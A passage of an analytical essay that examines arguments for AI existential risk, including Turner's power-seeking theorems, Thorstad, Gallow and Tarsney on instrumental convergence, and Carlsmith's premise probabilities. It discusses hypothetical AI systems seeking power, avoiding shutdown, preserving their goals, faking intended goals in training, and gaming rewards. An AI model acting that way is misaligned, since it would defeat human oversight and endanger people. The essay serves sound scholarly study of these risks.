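2. If people build goal-directed superhuman AI, the outcomes it wants will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Safe and useful goals seem hard to find, whereas goals that are useful for a while and then deadly seem easy to find (maximising a company's revenue might be one). Even if people found a good goal, they do not know how to make a system adopt it.
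3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. They might destroy humanity quickly, or gradually gain control because they are better than people at acquiring power and resources.

This argument is not deductively valid, and Grace does not present it as valid. If the three steps had probabilities of 80, 80 and 95 per cent, each given the steps before it, a bad future by this route would be about 61 per cent likely, which is well below "very likely".

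Grace lists the gaps she finds without ranking them. The first is that "goal-directed" may mean different things in claims 1 and 2. Claim 2 works best if a goal-directed system always does whatever maximises its utility function. Such a system usually has some reason to control anything that could affect its score. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but they become rivals if there is too little energy for both projects.

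The reasons for claim 1 may support only a much weaker kind of goal-directedness. Fully maximising utility takes more computation than any physical system can manage, so real agents, including people, at best approximate it. Grace calls these approximations pseudo-agents and describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also control the windows. Much further along, a system might keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

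Businesses may not want a system that would build the mining empire. Grace imagines a house-tidying machine that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The machine tidies reliably but does not search for strange new ways to make houses tidy. If utility maximisers tend to cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to prefer something more like this machine. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. The commercial success of AI agents since 2022 does not settle whether businesses want utility maximisers, because a system can work towards an objective for hours without any tendency to seize whatever might help.

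Coherence arguments favour utility maximisation, but Grace doubts that they guarantee it. She describes a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The system notices that something is wrong with its view of oranges and decides to value them the same as pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

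A defender can avoid the equivocation by using the strong meaning of "goal-directed" in both claims. Claim 1 then requires evidence that markets or training will make systems goal-directed enough to be dangerous. Grace points out that this depends on two unknowns: how strongly these forces push systems toward goal-directedness, and how much goal-directedness a disaster requires.

### How bad the goals are, and where power comes from

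Another gap concerns how far an AI's goals can differ from ours before the result is catastrophic. Human values vary from person to person, and a slightly misaligned AI's values might fall within the human range.

Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, because a future designed by something that lacked one human value could be worthless. If the designer lacked our dislike of boredom, for example, the future might consist of one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same way, because a face with no nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators trained on many faces hardly ever leave out the nose. People make such omissions when they draw a face or list their values from memory.

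Grace acknowledges a limit to the comparison with generated faces. A system that understands it is in training might pretend to have the intended goals, and its real goals could then be almost anything. Good behaviour in training may therefore not reveal a system's goals, whereas anyone can check whether a generated face has a nose.

Claim 3 has a gap too, because human power comes largely from society. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he benefits from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up over a long time. Even with John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. So we should not expect a single system somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons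 than a whole society can. If humans own the AI systems and keep what the systems earn, the systems may not gradually accumulate much power either.

This objection is strongest against a sudden takeover by a few systems slightly above human level. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating, and she accepts that a large enough collection of them could probably take over.

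Grace also tests the whole argument by replacing "superhuman AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations are goal-directed, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals society would want, and they can do things that no individual can. The parallel argument seems to show that corporations will probably ruin the future, but most people consider them a manageable problem. A defender can reply that corporations are made of people, or are not smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace accepts that these may be good reasons, but says they then need to be included in the original argument. For example, claim 3 could be limited to systems that do not depend on human cooperation. In 2022, she thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern overall, but did not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

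### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon make a similar complaint about a different word. Their reconstruction is:

1. Singularity claim: people could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Orthogonality thesis: any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Conclusion: superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk to humanity.

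They accept both premises, provided that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, but at a higher level. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. The argument would then be invalid for the same reason as "feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark", which uses "light" in two senses.

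AlphaGo illustrates why the singularity claim might need general intelligence. It is superhuman at finding good moves, but it is not a threat to humanity because it has no information about anything outside the game. Omohundro's chess computer is dangerous only because it can also reason about things beyond the board, such as its power supply, its opponent and its off switch. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a system flexible enough to endanger humanity would be like the general, and they ask why it would never reconsider its final goal.

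Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary system called "AlphaGo+++". In the usual story, this system could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find this distinction arbitrary.

They also consider two ways to repair the argument. The first assumes that no goal is better than any other, so the system has nothing to discover by reflecting. They object that people who warn about AI risk have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The second assumes that the system could know what is right without being motivated to do it. They reply that this assumption needs its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary to the argument. They conclude that nobody has yet produced a sound argument of this kind, but say they could be wrong.

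### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, and might sometimes do so. But he expects that it would rarely change that goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already has.

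Suppose an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers changing that goal to preserving ecosystems. It would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which in most situations means keeping its present one. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI promises to maintain a mountain of paperclips if the first AI changes its goal and threatens to destroy the first AI if it refuses. The first AI agrees because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

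Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A highly intelligent system can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe that it is. Similarly, AlphaGo+++ can consider whether killing everyone would have negative utility. If "utility" means games won, it will conclude that killing everyone would not, as long as the number of wins stays the same.

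This reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled such an agent to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three claims are true but does not rule it out. He also admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which is part of what is in dispute. Even if all three claims were true, humans would be safe only if the moral truths favoured their survival.

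Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* makes the third claim look less helpful to critics. Many philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right is motivated to do it. According to Dung, this is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Suppose a machine writes excellent ethics papers and then turns everyone into paperclips. Philosophers who hold this view can say that the machine never made a sincere moral judgement, but it would be just as dangerous.

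### The exchange on LessWrong

Müller and Cannon invited criticism of their paper on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. One reader said that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller and Cannon confirmed that they had meant "definitely", but accepted that the argument might not need such a strong premise.

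Another reader offered a counterexample, a mathematically defined agent called AIXI-tl, which would be superintelligent but would pursue a fixed reward forever. It would need too much computation for anyone to build. The reply, which the authors endorsed, was that such an agent does not reason about its goals at all. But anyone who accepts this reply concedes that an agent can be extremely capable in a wide range of environments without ever reconsidering its goal. General capability then does not logically require the kind of reflection that Müller and Cannon have in mind, though it might in a system that people could actually build.

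The authors also suggested a more formal version of the argument. Its first premise is that humanity faces an existential risk if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals. Its second is that there is such a prospect. This version is clearly valid, and it states the link between dangerous AI and risk to humans, which the original leaves implicit. The authors' doubt is now about the truth of the second premise, because they question whether one system could have both properties.

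The charge of equivocation defeats the short version of the argument if "intelligence" changes meaning, but it does not defeat every argument for AI existential risk. Carlsmith avoids the word by defining APS systems by what they can do, and Dung's premises refer to what an AI can do and what it tries to do. A critic can still argue that systems with these abilities would reconsider their goals and become benign. This is a claim about how such systems are likely to behave, so it needs evidence, and it counts against Alignment Difficulty or Power-Seeking in Carlsmith's version. Human reflection on goals is weak evidence for it, because people who reflect at length still disagree about what matters.

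The ambiguity in "can go with any goals" may matter more. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two readings. The modest reading is that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible. The much stronger one is that high intelligence is almost equally likely to go with any motivation. An author who defends the modest reading and then relies on the stronger one has changed the meaning of the premise.

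### Arguments without a power-seeking agent

All these reconstructions leave out some of the reasons people give for worrying about AI. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out ten arguments with premises and counterarguments. One, "competent non-aligned agents", is close to the arguments above. Another, the "second species argument", is a version of the comparison with chimpanzees. Five of the others do not require an AI system that seeks power for itself.

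- Loss of control via inferiority: AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people leave most decisions to it and lose control of the future. Grace and Young compare humans in this position to a child monarch surrounded by more competent advisers. A counterargument is that people already use software that is far better than they are at some tasks, and this does not seem to have disempowered them.
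- Loss of control via speed: AI makes events move so fast that people have no time for meaningful choices. However, AI may also speed up the ways in which people take part in decisions.
- Human non-alignment: AI gives some people enough power to create the future they want, and others would consider that future a catastrophe. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian might agree about present policies but want very different things if they had unlimited power. But this is a worry about anything that makes people more powerful.
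- Catastrophic tools: AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them. It is unclear, though, whether technologies that could cause extinction will be feasible soon, or whether anyone would use them.
- Multi-agent dynamics: competition can lead to results that none of the competitors want, and AI makes competition more intense. Grace and Young note that AI's effect on the world's many competitive situations is hard to predict.

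These arguments can hold even if a premise that the other reconstructions need is false. If every AI system did exactly what its user asked, Dung's premise 3 would be false, but a user could still ask for help with a biological weapon, and companies could still race each other into a situation that none of them wanted.

As Grace and Young summarise it, the multi-agent argument has two premises, that competition can produce results nobody wants and that AI will intensify competition, but no stated conclusion. To conclude that AI poses an existential risk, it needs a further premise that some of those results would be bad enough to end humanity or permanently disempower it. The argument from loss of control via inferiority does include a premise that connects the loss of control with a bad future, so it is easier to see what a critic would have to deny.

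The other three arguments on the list are less specific about how a catastrophe would happen. One is that developers do not understand how the systems they train work internally, and poorly understood systems are more likely to have undesired effects. Another is that AI will have very large impacts, and large impacts generally bring large risks. Grace and Young answer that electricity production also has very large impacts, yet nobody considers electricity producers an existential risk. The last argument appeals to expert opinion. The median member of various groups of researchers and forecasters often gives human extinction or similar disempowerment a probability between 0.4 and 5 per cent. But most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and Grace and Young know of none with a record of predicting speculative events more than five years ahead.

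Grace and Young warn that their ten arguments often describe the same scenarios or rely on the same evidence. Suppose competing companies leave more and more decisions to fast AI systems with the wrong goals, and the systems eventually take control. This scenario fits the arguments about competent non-aligned agents, inferiority, speed and multi-agent dynamics, so someone who added up the probabilities of each argument would count it four times.

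## Which premises does the conclusion depend on most?

A premise is load-bearing if removing or weakening it makes the conclusion fail or become much less likely. Three tests help to find such premises, and the traveller's argument about the 9.15 to the airport is simple enough to illustrate them.

- Delete the premise and see whether the conclusion still follows. Without the claim that airport trains leave from platform 4, knowing that the 9.15 goes to the airport does not tell the traveller where to stand.
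- Replace the premise with the weakest version that its defenders have established. If the records show only that most airport trains leave from platform 4, the traveller can expect the 9.15 there but should not count on it.
- Look for another route to the conclusion. If the departure board lists the 9.15 at platform 4, the traveller does not need a general rule about airport trains.

Deleting a premise means no longer relying on it, not assuming it is false. Deletion alone cannot rank premises, because a valid argument with no redundant premises fails if any one is deleted. Dung's argument, for example, fails without his fifth premise, but his definition of "capable" makes that premise almost certain, so it is not a weak point. The other two tests help find premises with less support than the conclusion requires.

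Instrumental convergence is a good claim to test because two of Carlsmith's six premises rely on it, yet it is not one of the six. Thorstad points out that defenders of Power-Seeking argue that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and defenders of Alignment Difficulty argue that it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help achieve.

Suppose we had no reason to believe in instrumental convergence. Developers might still deploy the system that overvalues green tea, but its faulty goal would give us no reason to expect it to seek power over people. Power-Seeking could still be true, but it would lose its main support. The case for Alignment Difficulty would be weaker too, because developers could make many mistakes about a system's goals without giving it a reason to seek power. The case for Possibility, Incentives and Catastrophe would be much the same.

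### Three versions of instrumental convergence

The second test requires stating clearly what defenders need to show and what they have shown. Thorstad names the two claims that Bostrom combines in his statement of instrumental convergence, and adds a stronger third claim.

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would make agents more likely to achieve their final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
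- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. Most people pursue some money, but hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find world domination unappealing.

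Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization either, as Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank showed. Gallow gives another reason in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Some people reply that seeking power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so the reply assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. But this answer does not cover the risk of failure, because a more capable system is less likely to fail whatever it wants.

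Carlsmith's argument depends on something close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A system that quietly uses more computing power than its operators intended is seeking power to some degree, but the operators might notice and stop it, or accept the expense. Because the Disempowerment premise concerns the combined effect of many systems, moderate power-seeking by each might be enough. But the disempowerment also has to be permanent, so the systems would have to keep their power when people tried to take it back.

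Even Goal Realization has critics. Gallow notes that having more options is not always useful, because choosing among them takes effort and other people may resent whoever has them. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support a dangerous form of convergence. Still, most of the dispute is about whether the stronger claims follow from Goal Realization.

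### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to do this mathematically. It represents an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The main result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, so only the states they end up in matter.

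Suppose a robot at a junction can either shut itself down for good or go to a kitchen, a library or a workshop and stay there forever. The rewards for these four end states are 4, 3, 2 and 1, in some order. The optimal policy is to choose the end state with the reward of 4, whether that is shutdown or one of the rooms.

A permutation of a reward function assigns the same numbers to the states in a different order. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among four end states, here shutdown and three rooms. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in three quarters of the cases. If there were 99 rooms, it would be optimal in 99 per cent of them. This follows from the number of rooms and doesn't require anything about them to be attractive.

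Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense and compare it to a vote. Each permutation of a reward function gets one vote, and an option wins if more permutations favour it than oppose it. Their general result is weaker than the figures in the example. It guarantees that avoiding shutdown will not lose the vote, whatever the starting reward function, and that it will win for at least some reward functions if the agent could stay permanently in at least two states other than shutdown.

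The same reasoning applies to larger environments. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive can lead to thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual scoring system.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by taking many possible reward functions and averaging how well the agent could do under each:

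POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from state s, with each reward multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

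For example, let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent is stuck with one such number, which is 1/2 on average. If it can instead choose between two permanent states, it gets the higher of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average, so it has more power.

Optimal policies do not always seek power in this sense, though it might seem true by definition that they do. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move gives the agent more power than another (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is optimal only a third of the time, because the more powerful position is a detour for most reward functions.

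The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. In a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relax some of these assumptions. They argue that a decision-maker need not be optimal to tend to seek power, as long as it is retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting, such as its reward function, would direct it towards different outcomes.

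### Does the theorem establish the premise?

Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorem in an argument for existential risk. One, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while the argument needs a claim about disempowering humanity. The theorem supports the Disempowerment premise, because it would help explain why operators could not simply switch off a system that already had a goal that required disempowering humanity, but it does not explain why a system would have such a goal.

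Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. One might argue that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and needs to stop humans from closing them off. Thorstad replies that people also like to keep their options open, but would not cause an existential catastrophe to do so. Agents with more options do have more power in the theorem's sense, but that doesn't show they are dangerous, since an agent that wants to save the whales gains this kind of power whenever it becomes better able to save them.

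This objection succeeds. Turner and colleagues present the claim about resources as a conjecture, and say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Resisting shutdown also might not require much power over people, since a system could hide a copy of itself and otherwise leave everyone alone.

An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes it as a universe divided into regions, where an agent moves resources to wherever they best serve its goals. An agent that doesn't care what happens in the region where humans live is willing to take all the resources there, but under the same mathematics, an agent that cares about that region most brings resources to it. The model therefore predicts disaster only if we add an assumption about what the agent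 wants.

The second objection is that the theorem does not identify a durable threat, meaning one that developers could not easily remove. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. Suppose the robot example still has three rooms, but Dreamland adds 100 states where the robot could stay forever. If we count every permutation of the rewards among all 103 equally, the highest reward falls in Dreamland about 97 per cent of the time. The reasoning that made shutdown unattractive now implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

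Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, developers can remove the threat by offering agents Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally, they can no longer predict its behaviour by counting states. The agent might treat Dreamland much like shutdown, even though Dreamland contains a hundred states and shutdown contains one.

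The Dreamland example shows that the result of counting reward functions depends on how we divide the world into states. We can make "most" reward functions favour either option without changing anything that matters to the agent. Dreamland is not very reassuring as a practical proposal, though. A system that spends its time counting sheep does no useful work, so developers would have a reason to train it to prefer the rooms. A real computer counting sheep would also still need electricity, and someone could unplug it.

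A defender can answer that some divisions are better than others. An agent that cares about the outside world may see important differences between curing a disease, winning a war and planting a forest, but none between counting one sheep and counting another. For such an agent, there are more worthwhile outcomes outside Dreamland. This answer is reasonable, but it assumes something about what the agent cares about, and Turner and colleagues' theorem was supposed to apply without such an assumption.

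Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder, and gives these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange these four values, and 18 of them make one of the crimes the best option. That is three quarters, as in the robot example, but it does not mean that Thorstad was ever likely to commit a crime, because his values came from his upbringing and moral understanding, not from a random draw among the 24 arrangements.

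The 2024 paper considers two readings of the claim about "most" rewards. The first is about a particular agent that is unsure which outcomes are good. But the agent's probabilities already account for that uncertainty, so the other permutations have no further effect on its choices. The second is about the different agents that developers might easily have built. On this reading, how training works matters, and the theorem has no model of training. Turner and colleagues make a similar point themselves, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

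The theorem is still useful despite this limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training gives the robot the intended goals nine times out of ten, and that a robot with those goals accepts shutdown. The tenth time, the rewards end up in a random order. Overall, the robot avoids shutdown 7.5 per cent of the time. The theorem can help with the case where training fails, but other evidence has to show how often it fails and whether the resulting goals are random or close to the intended ones.

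Turner and Tadepalli offer a speculative reason to think the theorem is relevant to trained systems. They suggest that different reward settings would produce different internal goals in an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. Even if this is right, it shows only that different training would produce different goals, not how likely each goal is.

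### Gallow's three biases

Part of Thorstad's criticism is specific to reinforcement learning. In the 2024 paper, he objects that the theorems describe agents wise enough to disempower humanity but simple enough to fit a basic model of reward. Gallow avoids this objection by using decision theory, which does not assume any particular kind of training. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about what she wants. We choose at random how much she likes each way the world might turn out. Sia then acts rationally, choosing the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how much she likes its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

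Gallow proves that, in any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse, even if A is seizing a country's power stations and B is gardening. Her goals may differ greatly from ours, but we can't infer from that alone which of two particular things she will prefer.

This is compatible with the robot example. If we compare shutdown only with the library, each is equally likely to have the higher reward. The three-quarters figure comes from comparing shutdown with three rooms at once. Gallow gives a similar example in which Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With four prizes, the first has an even chance of beating any given one of the others but only a one in four chance of being the best, so Sia will probably wait.

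Gallow finds three biases in Sia, an agent with random desires. She is more likely to choose an option that gives her more choices later, one that leaves less to chance, and, in many decisions, one that preserves her current desires. He does not find a general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources.

An agent who wants more choices does not necessarily want to stay alive. Gallow shows this with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing may lead to more choices later, a randomly selected Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option, even though playing might kill her.

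The biases can also conflict. Seizing power might give Sia more choices, but people would fight back in unpredictable ways, so it might also leave more to chance. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case. Removing humans might even reduce the number of choices Sia faces, because other agents tend to force new decisions on her.

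An action may be unlikely even when a bias clearly favours it. A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but is very unlikely to choose either. So even if Sia is slightly more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote herself to gardening, that does not show she is likely to exterminate humanity. Bostrom's argument needs this stronger claim to show that catastrophe is the default outcome.

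Gallow chooses the value Sia gives each possible world independently, so if she likes a world with a thousand paperclips, she is no more likely to like one with a thousand and one. Many goals that people worry about do not work like this. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible has similar reasons to want metal in almost every situation. The independence assumption may therefore leave out some of the convergence that Bostrom had in mind. But a critic can reply that goals like the paperclip system's are a special class, and that defenders need evidence that AI systems will have them.

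Southan, Ward and Semler question one of the biases that Gallow finds. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. If they are right, there is less reason to expect a system to resist changes to its goals than Gallow and Bostrom suppose.

### Tarsney's defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to defend the part of the instrumental convergence idea that he thinks is true. Like Gallow, he considers agents that maximise expected utility and have random goals. He assumes only that no outcome is more likely than any other to be the one the agent likes, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and that the agent does not value all outcomes equally. Unlike Gallow, he does not assume that the agent's attitudes to different outcomes are independent.

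He treats power as the ability to influence how likely outcomes are. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do from another, and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the stronger position. If the stronger position would let the agent improve on any result available from the weaker one, whatever its goals, the agent is almost certain to choose the stronger position and would even accept some risk to reach it.

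Survival is an example, under some idealisation. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so a living one can usually achieve the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Money, energy and computing power are also examples, to the extent that they help with every goal. This seems to conflict with Gallow's finding that there is no general bias towards survival. The results differ partly because Gallow lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about. She might value a world in which she shuts down differently from one in which she survives and does nothing, even if everything else is the same. Tarsney's basic model cannot represent this preference if both paths lead to the same final outcome.

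Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely fit his model neatly. Gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another, and which is better depends on the agent's goals. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between two positions. In one, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving a one in three chance of each of the others. In the other, it can make one outcome 50 per cent likely, leaving a one in six chance of each of the rest.

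| Agent's values | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of favouring one outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent would rather be able to prevent the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent would rather be able to promote the one outcome it wants. We cannot say which position a random agent would choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that, under his assumptions, no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

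Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can make any outcome certain can get the one it likes best, and so cannot do better in any other position. Nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Even these agents might not try if they expected to do very well without it, or if trying would mean sacrificing much of what they want. In a world with many competing agents, where none could hope to dominate, the thesis might be of little use in predicting what they would do.

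More than one person can also have power over the same thing. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. One agent's power reduces another's when they want different things and neither will give way. An argument that moves from an AI seeking power to it disempowering humanity therefore needs a further premise that the AI and humans would be in such a conflict. Whether that premise holds depends on what the AI wants.

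### The version that survives

A modest form of Goal Realization holds, namely that more power is useful for most goals if it adds options without removing others or requiring too much sacrifice. Goal Pursuit holds for some idealised agents with random goals, which tend to prefer having more options. Tarsney's agents also tend to prefer survival when it requires no sacrifice. None of these results establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for a wide range of intelligent agents.

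But Carlsmith needs only the narrower claim that some of the systems people deploy will seek power on a large enough scale. The defensible version of the premise is that an AI system will probably try to disempower humanity if five conditions hold: (1) it consistently pursues goals in the outside world, (2) it would achieve them much better with nearly absolute power, (3) it has a good chance of getting that power without giving up too much, (4) it can get that power only in ways that harm humanity, and (5) it does not care enough about people or their authority to hold back.

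It is hard to deny that a system meeting all these conditions would be dangerous, but people disagree about whether anyone will build one. Alignment Difficulty covers whether systems will lack the right scruples, since that depends on training, and Disempowerment covers whether they will have a good chance of success. Instrumental convergence explains why a system that meets these conditions would seek power, but it doesn't establish how many systems will meet them. Replacing the strong version with the conditional one therefore makes the conclusion depend more on Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment.

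Proving that more reward functions favour seeking power would do little to support the conditional version. Knowing what goals trained systems acquire would help more, and experiments now provide some evidence about this.

### Is there a route around it?

The third test is whether someone could reach the conclusion without instrumental convergence. Thorstad considers an argument that starts from misalignment instead. Its first premise is that people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned systems, and its second is that such systems would be likely to pursue some values far enough to disempower humanity. If both are true, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit follows without any theorem about random goals.

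The conclusion depends heavily on the degree of misalignment, as the green tea example showed. Thorstad describes two forms that might be severe enough to support it. In catastrophic underweighting, a system cares much too little about human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, it may care about people but values some other goal so much that a feasible amount of success would outweigh the harm. Suppose a system counts human disempowerment as a loss of a million points and each new paperclip as a gain of one. It would accept our disempowerment in exchange for just over a million paperclips.

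Defenders give two main reasons to expect faults like these. One is that developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, an agent was supposed to keep tomatoes watered, but its reward depended on how many dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. The other is that a goal that works in training may fail elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

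Thorstad accepts that such faults will occur but doubts that they will grow to a catastrophic scale. The agents that hoarded keys were very simple, whereas language models have learned from text covering most of human knowledge and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This single conversation is evidence that the model could recognise the problem, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had the opportunity.

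The argument from misalignment still relies partly on instrumental convergence, because it needs a narrow version of Goal Realization. A system that wants too many paperclips needs a reason to disempower humanity, and the reason is that power would help it make paperclips. This claim concerns only that system's goals and circumstances, so the argument does not require power to be useful for most goals, or most possible agents to seek it.

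Several of the arguments that Grace and Young list, such as those about catastrophic tools and loss of control via inferiority, do not depend on any AI system developing an unintended desire for power.

Carlsmith's conclusion depends heavily on instrumental convergence, but the broader conclusion that AI poses an existential risk depends on it less. Carlsmith's conclusion is specifically about misaligned systems that seek power, and it would be much less likely if power did not help such systems achieve their goals. Someone who came to reject instrumental convergence should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by more than their estimate of the chance of all existential catastrophes involving AI.

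## What do probabilities attached to each premise show?

In April 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability: 65 per cent for Possibility, 80 for Incentives, 40 for Alignment Difficulty, 65 for Power-Seeking, 40 for Disempowerment and 95 for Catastrophe. Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true:

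0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith therefore estimated about a 5 per cent chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He thought he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent, in a note that gives no new figures for the premises.

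The probabilities attached to each premise are subjective: they express how confident someone is in it. Nobody can calculate them from past cases, as an insurer can for house fires, because there are no records of past AI takeovers. Carlsmith based his figure for Possibility on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. For Incentives, his main doubt was that collections of specialised systems might perform most tasks. He expected perfect alignment to be very hard, but he put Alignment Difficulty below 50 per cent because training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot and testing might expose many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them.

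The figure rises again for Power-Seeking because it is conditional on misaligned systems being much easier to build than aligned ones and still looking attractive. In that case, Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to use them and others to feel pressure to follow. He gave Disempowerment 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, need not lead to it. He admitted that he had not thought much about Catastrophe.

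### The superforecasters' figures

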